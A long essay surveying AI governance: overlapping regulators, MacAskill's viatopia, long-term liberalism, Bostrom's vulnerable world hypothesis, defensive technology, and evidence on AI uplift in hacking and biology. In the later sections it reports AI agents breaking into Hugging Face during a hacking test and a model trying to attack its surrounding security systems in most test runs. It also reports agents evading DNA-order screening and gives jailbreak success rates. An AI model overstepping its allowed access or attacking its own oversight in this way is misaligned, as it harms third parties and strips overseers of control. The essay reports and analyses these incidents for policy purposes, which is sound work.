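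Frontier AI offers fewer chances to learn by trial and error. If the computing power used in training keeps growing as fast as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report, systems would change so much over a decade that a rule that worked at the start might be useless by the end. The worst failures might leave no one alive to learn from them. There are also few developers to compare, and they keep much of what goes wrong private.

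Many AI failures are smaller than that. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, or an agent that deletes a customer's files, does harm that people can study and correct. Polycentric governance can work for harms like these because different regulators can try different rules and compare results. It is much less suited to a danger that shows no warning signs until it is severe. Near misses could provide some of the missing warning, as they do in aviation, but only if developers report them and someone outside the company examines the reports.

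### Do today's AI authorities correct one another?

Several authorities already oversee frontier AI. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, allows the European Commission to enforce its rules on general-purpose models from August 2026. The EU has since postponed the start of the act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

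In the United States, individual states have taken the lead. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

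Other American bills rely on private oversight. The first draft of California's SB 813, from 2025, had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and gave certified developers a defence against some injury claims. A 2025 draft of California's AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with the state and gave the public a way to report their misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 also provides for audits. Competition among private certifiers could work quite differently from competition among towns, because unhappy residents move to towns with better police, while developers have reason to move to the certifier that scrutinises them least.

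The newest arrangements have no legal force. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that the two governments will open a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks.

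These bodies do take some account of one another. Hochul said New York's law built on California's, and California's SB 53 lets the state accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule. A developer that operates in many jurisdictions may also find it easiest to follow the strictest rule in all of them. The US-China channel could be valuable if each side used it to warn the other about an accident.

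There is much less sign that these authorities correct one another. Copying a neighbour's law spreads a rule before anyone knows whether it works. Correction would mean that an auditor in Illinois changed its tests after an incident in California, or that an investigation in Brussels exposed something New York had missed. Some of this may happen later, since New York's law has not taken effect. At present, the system meets Vincent Ostrom's conditions poorly. A state is much smaller than the area a frontier model affects, and cooperation consists mostly of adopting similarly worded laws. Courts can settle disputes between American states and the federal government, but no court has authority over both the United States and China.

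### One rule or many?

Wood, Murtazashvili and Madison (2025), in *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI*, want to keep governance decentralised. They argue that generative AI grew through open experiment and shared norms, much like one of Hayek's spontaneous orders, but they accept that such orders can be "perverse". Their examples include conspiracy networks, election manipulation and violent militias, all of which AI can strengthen by making persuasive material cheaper to produce and spreading it further. As a remedy, they propose soft law (guidance without legal force) and private governance within a federal structure.

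The diagnosis is more convincing than the proposed remedy of soft law. Soft law can change quickly to keep up with the technology, and it may be enough for a company that wants to behave well. But members of a violent militia do not want anyone to correct them, and a company that refuses to serve them may lose their business to a competitor. Guidance alone lacks the monitors and penalties that the successful commons usually had.

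Advocates of uniform rules argue that a developer serving fifty states may face fifty definitions of a serious incident, which is especially hard for small companies with fewer lawyers. They also argue that a strict state gains little if a developer can move to another state and still reach the same customers. President Trump supported uniformity in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But removing state laws does not create a federal one, and a country could end up with uniformly weak rules.

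A single regulator would also make its mistakes everywhere at once, and nobody could compare its results with those of a different approach. That is a serious drawback when so little is known about which rules work. An international agreement may also contain only what the most reluctant government will sign.

Under Vincent Ostrom's first condition, a government should match the area that a problem affects, so polycentric theory itself calls for common rules where harm crosses every border. A model that can help someone design a pathogen can do so in Ohio or in Osaka, so it makes sense for governments to share the testing, as the efficient police departments shared laboratories. Whether a school should let an AI system grade essays depends on local circumstances, and towns can try different answers. Governments could also keep separate laws but agree on what counts as an incident and how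 developers should report it, which would make their results comparable.

Shared testing would need more trust than current arrangements do. A laboratory that served both American and Chinese regulators would have to examine models that each country regards as strategic assets, and the two governments have so far agreed only to talk.

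## Can institutions keep options open without choosing a destination?

People may get only one attempt at some decisions about advanced AI, such as who owns the resources of space or whether digital minds may vote, whereas Alanya's fishers could replace a bad rule the following season. The fourth family of designs tries to delay such decisions until people understand them better. Its main recent version is viatopia, MacAskill's name for a society that may be far from ideal but is well placed to reach a near-best future, even without knowing what that future looks like.

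### What counts as a viatopia?

"Viatopia" means "by way of this place". MacAskill compares it to the higher ground that lost travellers climb before they choose a route, and to the education of a teenager who does not yet know which career to follow. A footnote to the Effective Altruism Forum version of his essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), gives the formal definition. A society is a viatopia if its expected value, the probability-weighted average value of its possible futures, is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today.

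If the best feasible outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 90 and a 40 per cent chance of a worthless one has an expected value of 54. Under the formal definition, that society qualifies as a viatopia, while one certain to reach 45 does not. The definition therefore allows a large risk of disaster, although the essay informally describes a viatopia as having very low catastrophic risk.

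In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gave figures close to his own views that put the present world far below the threshold of half. On these figures, humanity has a better than 80 per cent chance of avoiding extinction or a comparable disaster this century, but a civilisation that survives will achieve less than 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. At exactly 80 and 10 per cent, the expected value today is 8 per cent of that best future. Removing all risk of disaster would raise it to 10 per cent, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent. These are one philosopher's guesses, and he admits that nobody knows how far people can deliberately improve the long-run future.

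MacAskill describes a viatopia without specifying its destination by borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's societal primary goods would help a society whatever future its members aimed for. They include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions for choosing well, such as debates in which better arguments win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. He calls the list provisional.

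MacAskill contrasts this approach with utopianism and with what the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, which means fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. His objection to piecemeal engineering is that superintelligence will raise many huge problems at once. For example, somebody will have to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain time for safety, and knowing that both are urgent doesn't settle which matters more.

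Two comments on MacAskill's post question this contrast. Simon Goldstein asked for cases in which a viatopian would act differently from a piecemeal reformer, since both want abundance and peace. Claims on distant star systems are one such case, because a piecemeal reformer would leave them alone while they are not yet a problem for anyone. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. The answer is fairly easy for part of the list, because almost any plan for the future goes better if a pandemic has not killed most of the people who would carry it out. It is much harder to say which debates let better arguments win, because people who disagree about values often also disagree about which arguments are better.

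### Laws that expire and claims that wait

In "How to Make the Future Better", a part of *Better Futures*, MacAskill proposes some tools, including explicitly temporary commitments, which are laws or institutions that end after a set period unless people reauthorise them. Thomas Jefferson similarly told James Madison that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living.

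An expiry date changes what happens when people disagree about a rule. If an assembly of 100 members needs 67 votes to amend a permanent rule, any 34 members who benefit from the rule can keep it for ever. If the rule lapses after 20 years unless a majority renews it, those 34 need another 17 votes to keep it, and the rest of the assembly gets a chance to reconsider.

A temporary start can also make an agreement possible. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations over permanent agreements started after five years and took another four. MacAskill says the interim terms helped bring in countries other than the United States, and suggests similar terms for an international project to build advanced AI.

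He also suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years, since AI may compress decades of change into a few years. Suppose a law lasted for as much computing as the world would do in 20 years at today's rate. If annual computing grew fourfold each year, the law would expire after about two and a half years.

MacAskill notes as a drawback that groups may spend heavily on gaining influence whenever a renewal approaches. His suggestion that decisions about AI rights should be temporary, because nobody yet knows which decisions are correct, creates another. In the model of humans and AIs described earlier, peace depends on trade with no foreseeable last round. If an AI's property rights had a known expiry date, the AI would have a reason to attack just before it. Renewing the rights years before they expired would reduce this danger but give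 people less chance to change their minds.

Limits on early claims in space also keep open the choice of what to do with its resources. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company with a brief lead in technology could use that energy to outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. People can still decide to divide unowned resources equally, auction them or leave them as wilderness, but once somebody holds them, others can change the arrangement only with the holder's consent or by force.

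MacAskill lists several possible limits on claims in space. Governments could require international approval for large claims, or agree that nobody may take most of the sun's output or most of the reachable star systems this century. The limits could take effect only when needed, for instance once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. He thinks such clauses would meet little resistance now, since hardly anyone in the field expects rapid expansion into space within the next few decades. But American law has allowed companies to own and sell what they extract from asteroids since 2015, so the default already favours early claims.

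Slower AI development would postpone many decisions at once. Rival countries face a prisoner's dilemma over slowing down, though MacAskill thinks they would probably detect each other's cheating, which makes cooperation easier. He also considers letting one country or coalition build a large enough lead that it could slow down without falling behind. This would give everyone else more time only if the leader chose to slow down, and he acknowledges that a leader so far ahead could become an autocrat.

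The goals of AI systems matter too. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill suggested giving AI the broad goal of keeping power widely distributed and people able to reflect, instead of a narrow view of what is good. He argues that it is easier to give AI a method for improving its values than a correct set of values, because a slightly faulty method may correct itself, whereas an AI with slightly faulty values will probably try to preserve them. But he doubts that companies will build AI this way, because they want models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial.

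### Do markets and elections already do this?

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that markets under democratic government are the best institutions for the far future, a thesis they call long-term liberalism. They think these institutions may need radical updating, but that humanity can find good futures without a new kind of institution, because prices and elections already help people discover and correct their mistakes.

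Prices keep options open because they reward people for finding substitutes that no planner has listed, as in Hayek's tin example. Goldstein and Salib accept that AI could combine information better than past planners did, but they repeat Hayek's point that much of that information emerges only when people trade.

Elections make policies provisional. The losers accept the result because they expect a chance to win later. Voters who notice that things are going badly can remove the people in charge without knowing which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib think this ability will become more valuable, because the range of possible futures is widening and a dictator with a greatly extended life could keep a bad policy in place for centuries. Regular elections put a time limit on a whole government, roughly as MacAskill's expiry clauses would on a single law.

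How well these institutions protect options depends partly on who has money. Goldstein's comment on MacAskill's post claimed that markets without market failures would maximise social welfare. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has worked with MacAskill on these questions, replied that the relevant economic theorem shows only that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. A world in which one person lived wonderfully and eight billion lived in misery could meet that condition. A companion theorem shows that markets can reach the best outcome after a suitable transfer of wealth, but then most of the benefit may come from the transfer. Goldstein agreed that redistribution was essential, and the paper relies on voters to demand it, even if AI takes most jobs.

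Markets also give little weight to people who do not yet exist. Nobody today will pay much for an option that only people in the year 2300 could use. Goldstein and Salib treat this as a market failure. They expect longer lives to reduce it, because someone who hopes to live for millennia has selfish reasons to look after the future. But they admit that such a person would rather invest in things only that person could enjoy than in things that also benefit the unborn.

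Elections have a different gap, because later voters cannot undo every decision. A government elected in 2060 could repeal a tax passed in 2056, but it could not easily call back a fleet of spacecraft launched in 2057 to claim other star systems. Limits on early claims are meant for cases like this, and they are compatible with everything else Goldstein and Salib want.

Goldstein and Salib argue that permanent lock-in would require an institution with uncontested economic and military power, and that none has ever existed. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to stop one from forming. MacAskill thinks AI could change this, because whoever controls the first superintelligence might soon control nearly all the world's effective labour and grow into something like a world government. When Goldstein and Salib discussed their paper on Forethought's podcast, they considered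 how AI could make autocracy more competitive, since a ruler with loyal AI soldiers and officials would no longer need a coalition of human supporters. Their argument from error correction is strong as long as democracy lasts, but gives little reason to expect democracy to survive.

Goldstein and Salib also disagree with MacAskill about whether locked-in values would matter much. They think people whose values never improved could still do well, because markets serve whatever preferences people have. They concede that this is less reassuring if a good life consists of pleasure, friendship or art rather than simply getting what one wants. MacAskill worries that a future could be wonderful by today's standards and still fall far short of what was possible, but someone who judges a society by its members' satisfaction has little reason to share that worry.

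### A certain 45 or a gamble on 50

Goldstein and Salib test viatopia by comparing two strategies. In the first, a small group with good morals seizes power, ends democracy and steers society indefinitely. This has a 20 per cent chance of producing a society worth 50 per cent of the maximum. The example treats failure as worth nothing, so the expected value is 0.2 × 50 = 10. The second strategy keeps markets and democracy and is certain to produce a society worth 45 per cent. Its expected value is more than four times as high, but only the seizure of power has any chance of reaching the threshold.

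The example shows that nobody should simply maximise the chance of reaching a viatopia, but MacAskill's definition does not require this. He could use the threshold to describe a good position for society and still choose between strategies by their expected value, which favours the liberal strategy by 45 to 10. He also defines an outcome as the whole history of a society, so people who think a coup spoils whatever follows can deny that it would lead to a near-best outcome.

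The two sides also measure value against different benchmarks. Goldstein and Salib compare societies with the physically possible maximum, while MacAskill compares them with the best feasible outcome, which could be much lower. If the best feasible outcome were worth 80 per cent of the physical maximum, a society worth 45 per cent of that maximum would achieve 56 per cent of the best feasible outcome and would count as a viatopia after all.

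The main disagreement is about how much liberal institutions would achieve, and the example assumes an answer. If they were certain to achieve 45, the coup would need a better than 90 per cent chance of success to have the higher expected value. If they were certain to achieve 15, a case Goldstein and Salib also consider, the coup would need more than a 30 per cent chance. Goldstein and Salib say that liberalism might achieve only 10, and then the two strategies tie. MacAskill expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10 per cent of the best feasible future. Anyone that pessimistic cannot reject the coup on these numbers alone. They would have to object to the seizure of power itself, or doubt that people who are sure of their own good morals have a one in five chance of producing a good society.

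### How long can people reflect?

Ord and MacAskill had earlier proposed a long reflection, in which humanity first makes itself safe from calamity and then debates what a flourishing society would be. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill wrote that it would be worth spending many centuries on such a reflection before taking irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. He now treats it as one possible kind of viatopia.

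Goldstein and Salib object that liberal societies grow and that growth brings radical change. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year is about 370 times as large after 200 years. A reflection of that length would have to either block this growth, which might require bans on AI development and space settlement, or happen while growth transformed people's lives. They ask how a reflection during such growth would differ from the argument about values that liberal societies have been having for centuries.

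A society could avoid this choice by letting its economy grow and forbidding only a few irreversible acts. Such a ban would be far less oppressive than a ban on growth, but it would become harder to enforce as the economy grew. A space mission that would cost a tenth of the world's output today would cost less than 0.03 per cent of it if output were 370 times as large. Eventually a city or a wealthy family might be able to afford one.

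In the viatopia essay, MacAskill no longer assumes that reflection must take a long time, because superintelligent AI could do a lot of thinking very quickly. This partly answers Goldstein and Salib's objection, which is mainly to the older proposal. However, the same AI could also speed up economic growth. If output doubled every six months, which MacAskill calls highly destabilising, it would grow 370-fold in a little over four years. A short reflection helps only if AI speeds up people's judgement at least as much as it speeds up the events they have to judge.

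Shorter reflection is clearly safer. Suppose that reflecting would double the value of the future, but that each year of waiting brings some risk of a disaster that leaves nothing of value, and that settling the question at once would end that risk. A 200-year reflection is then worthwhile only if the annual risk is below about 0.35 per cent, while a five-year reflection is worthwhile at an annual risk of up to about 13 per cent.

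Even if AI does most of the thinking, people still have to decide what to do with its conclusions. Goldstein and Salib imagine an AI that does millions of years' worth of human thinking in an hour. Forcing society to obey it would be illiberal. But they suspect that an AI that had to persuade people like anybody else would have little effect, because its conclusions might seem too strange.

Wei Dai, commenting on MacAskill's post, doubted that people could agree on what counts as good reflection. He thought this would take a breakthrough in understanding how philosophy works that was convincing enough for everyone to accept. A Forethought podcast episode raises a related problem. People may be unable to tell whether an AI is better than they are at philosophy, and developers who select against moral conclusions that look weird to humans could lock in something mediocre. Extra time for reflection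 would not solve either problem if everyone used it to train AI systems to agree with their own views.

### Which options count?

Keeping options open is partly a choice of destination, though a much looser one than choosing a utopia. Viatopia rules out extinction and permanent autocracy, which few people want. MacAskill leaves the destination open beyond that, but nobody can apply his threshold for a viatopia without first deciding how good each remaining future would be. Imagine a society with a 60 per cent chance of filling the galaxy with happy digital minds and a 40 per cent chance of leaving it as wilderness. Someone who values only happiness would give this society an expected value of 60 and call it a viatopia, while someone who values only wilderness would give it 40 and disagree.

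Some options also close others. If people ban digital minds for a century, those minds miss whatever lives they would have had. If people create billions of them with full rights, people can later return to a world without them only by killing them. A law that postpones the decision for ten years bans digital minds for those ten years.

Other options have value only because people give them up. Goldstein and Salib draw on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a rich elite faces a possible revolt by the poor. The elite could promise higher taxes on itself, but the poor expect it to break the promise once the danger passes, so they revolt anyway. Giving the poor the vote prevents the revolt because the elite cannot easily take the vote back, and so gives up the option to change its mind.

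Long-term liberalism would close some options as well. If AIs could vote, anyone with enough computing power could make millions of copies that shared their politics and win every election. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping the AIs' share of the vote or limiting how fast AIs reproduce, and they think many of these rules would have to be in a constitution that ordinary majorities could not change. *The freedom of future people* (Schmidt 2023), an earlier and different defence of long-term liberalism, argues that liberals should care about freedom in the far future too. Schmidt thinks this can justify restricting some freedoms now, for example to limit climate change, although he expects present and future freedom to coincide much of the time.

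A slower transition to advanced AI would delay cures, and some patients would die who might otherwise have lived. Goldstein and Salib add that every year of delay in settling space puts more of the universe permanently out of reach, though they do not estimate how much. The delay in cures would harm people who are ill now, while the benefits of a wiser decision would go mostly to people who are not yet born.

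Somebody must therefore decide which choices are important enough to postpone, and the voting rule can determine the outcome before any debate. Suppose a council of governments must approve every claim outside the solar system. If approval must be unanimous, a single government that opposes settlement can block it for ever. If claims are instead banned for 20 years, and every member must agree to renew the ban, a single government that favours settlement can end it. Majority voting would take this power away from individual governments, but the council would first have to agree on how many votes each government gets.

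## Can many independent communities survive when catastrophic attacks become cheap?

Rules of conduct, rights of exit and overlapping authorities let communities make their own mistakes, so others can learn from them. This works only if a mistake or a crime in one community does not destroy the others. Viatopia depends on the same condition, because a catastrophe could leave nobody to make the later choice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that technology may one day cause this condition to fail in any world governed roughly as ours is.

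### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. A ball cannot be put back once it is drawn, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck.

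Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", changes one fact about physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not explain the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If the government closed every physics department, some of the banned physicists would work out why, and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. The police could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. In the optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant surveillance, while in the pessimistic one, order breaks down altogether.

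The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

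- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

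| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Easy nukes | Preventive policing, and global governance if some states refuse to police |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | Global governance |
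| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than scientists expect | Global governance, plus surveillance if the damaging acts are hard to see |
| 0 | People go ahead with a technology that has a hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, though Bostrom thinks this a weak safeguard |

Whether a technology creates a type 1 vulnerability depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm one successful attack would do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could release a disease that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

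Bostrom thinks stopping technological progress would be unrealistic and disastrous in itself, but slowing the most dangerous research while speeding up protective research could buy time. Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. He estimates that halving the number of willing attackers, the "apocalyptic residual", might remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the type 1 risk, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose it could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers then lowers the chance of disaster by about 7.5 percentage points (log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4).

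Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive discoveries that make catastrophic attacks easy would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

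He does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that this protection would be worth the risk of despotism. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

### Why pluralist orders are especially exposed

Pluralists deliberately preserve the features of the default condition in their designs. Limits on policing protect people who live differently from their neighbours. Without a world government, each community can choose its own rules. People's varied motives are a large part of the case for having different communities.

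Bostrom considers a technology that would let one person start a pandemic that kills billions. He thinks it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means to prevent this. A state that refused to adopt them because it valued freedom or privacy too highly would be, in his words, a "delinquent member of the international community". Nozick's framework is meant to protect communities that make such choices.

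In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick allows people to forbid an act that might harm them if they compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. A ban on keeping a deadly virus at home would fit this principle easily. It is much less clear who would owe compensation to whom if everybody had to wear a camera.

Nozick's filter device could also fail, because a community that experiments with lax security could destroy its neighbours as well as itself. Hayek's rules have a related weakness, since they mostly require people to pay compensation after they have done harm, which is useless if no court or victim survives.

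The risk of catastrophe can grow quickly as more people become able to cause one. Suppose, for illustration, that each capable person or group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. With 1,000 such actors, the chance of fifty years without a catastrophe is (1 − 0.00001)^50,000, or about 61 per cent. If cheaper technology raises their number to a million, and each is no more likely to attack than before, the expected number of catastrophes is ten a year and the chance of even one safe year is about 1 in 22,000. To bring the chance of fifty safe years back to 61 per cent, police would have to stop 99.9 per cent of the attacks.

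If fifty communities each have a 99 per cent chance of preventing a shared catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5 per cent. Holding this joint risk to 1 per cent would require each community to be about 99.98 per cent reliable. If one community then slipped to 90 per cent, the joint risk would rise to about 11 per cent, even if the other forty-nine stayed at 99.98 per cent.

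A world government could tighten controls where they were weakest. In a pluralist order, nobody has the authority to do this, and someone planning an attack can use the right of exit to move to the community with the weakest controls. But a world government would not automatically do better, because it would have just as many people to watch and could be bad at it.

### Making defence easier

Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, would rather change which technologies people have. His approach, defensive accelerationism or d/acc, is to speed up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) largely agrees with Bostrom about the problem. He thinks free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy, and that when it is hard, a period of general conflict is likely to follow,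 and then rule by the strongest.

He illustrates the idea with a story about a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already have good air filters, and people carry devices that detect the virus. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak dies out within two months.

Partial compliance could be enough to stop some diseases from spreading. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect three others, and that air filters reduce this to two. If 60 per cent of people then take precautions that stop them from infecting anyone, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks, even though 40 per cent of people do nothing. In the example of the fifty communities, prevention needed 99.98 per cent reliability from everyone, so a defence that still works when many people ignore it suits a pluralist order far better. But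 if each infected person would normally infect ten others, the same measures would reduce the average only to about 2.7, and the outbreak would keep growing.

Resilience means planning for some attacks to succeed and limiting the damage. A hospital with offline backups and its own generator can keep treating patients after an attack on the network. Communities that run different systems are less likely to fail together, but in practice many use the same few operating systems and browsers. Resilience also has limits against a weapon like an easy nuke, for which Bostrom thinks there may be no adequate protection.

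Defences also take time to build. The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people worried about AI safety, who argued that strong AI might arrive in only three years, before most of the filters, vaccines and secure software were ready.

### Is attack pulling ahead in cybersecurity?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's hacking ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). Its November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was eight months. Over two years, the slower rate would make the tasks eight times as long and the faster one about 34 times. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in spring 2026, substantially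 exceeded both trends.

AISI also has models attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. These networks were small and had no active defenders, and the models started with access to them, so AISI cannot tell how well the models would do against defended systems.

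OpenAI has since tested a newer model on better-protected software. In September 2026 it classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. This is a company's assessment of its own product, and defeating a piece of software is different from defeating an organisation whose staff are watching for intruders. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Hanson's doubt about the trend, at least in cybersecurity.

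In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a test of hacking ability that OpenAI had given them. This danger differs from Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, which consists of people with extreme motives. If agents can mount attacks on their own, the number of capable actors depends partly on how many agents people run, and someone with enough computing power can run a great many.

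OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards, the July incident and early evidence about Astra, a model that was not involved in it. The company paused some of its training for two weeks. It later built a test in which agents could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, although Astra may behave differently in untested situations. OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the weakness was inside the developer, and a community that regulated only products would have missed it.

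Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. A repair to widely used software can protect millions of computers, but only once their owners install it, and an attacker needs to find only one computer without it. Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more may therefore depend less on the AI itself than on how quickly people repair their systems, and a small community with few specialists is likely to be slow.

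### How much does AI help a novice in the laboratory?

The evidence in biology is more reassuring, but it comes from older models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Among those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it, a difference well within the range of chance.

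People with AI did get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see physical techniques demonstrated.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Even a modest effect could matter, because if AI raised the number of capable actors in the earlier example from 1,000 to 1,400, the chance of fifty safe years would fall from 61 to about 50 per cent. On the other hand, a real attacker would also have to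 obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps into one project, none of which the trial required.

AI helps much more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as those with only the internet. The results may also be changing as models improve. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two trials from 2024 that found no significant benefit and a later one with Claude Opus 4 that found a 2.53-fold improvement. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of newer models, but the participants only wrote plans, and the result was not statistically significant.

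In biology, the need for practical skill still seems to protect people from most would-be attackers. That protection would weaken if machines did the laboratory work, and according to the biosecurity review, AI systems have already planned and carried out some physical experiments by themselves.

### Liability and insurance

Buterin also favours making people liable for damage that AI does with their help. He would start with users, because they decide what to do with the AI. But some users are anonymous or could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to the companies that build models or offer them as a service. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. The owners of a data centre or laboratory would then have a reason to guard against harm to strangers as well as to themselves.

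Liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent damage that exceeds the company's worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk, although society would gain even if it spent nearly a hundred times as much.

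Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap. If the company had to carry $1 trillion of cover, an insurer would charge at least $1 billion a year for it. The insurer would also have good reason to inspect the company and offer a lower premium for better precautions. But insurers usually base their prices on past claims, and there are none for disasters of this kind. And no insurer could pay for the devastation of civilisation.

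Neither measure deters someone who wants civilisation to end, but both can give the owners of laboratories, computers and AI models a reason to keep such a person out, without anyone having to watch the whole population. They therefore fit Hayek's kind of order well, as long as all the communities where these owners live enforce the rules.

### Controls at a few developers or suppliers

If every attacker needs something that only a few organisations supply, those organisations can turn away suspicious customers. Bostrom suggests leaving DNA manufacture to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. These companies would have to keep improving how they screen orders. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents have done better than the median human expert on a test of evading such screening.

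AI developers can also restrict their most dangerous products. OpenAI planned a general release of Astra but at first limited its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In tests that used known methods of bypassing safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but refusals alone would still not stop a patient attacker. OpenAI adds other safeguards, such as software that looks for misuse and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts.

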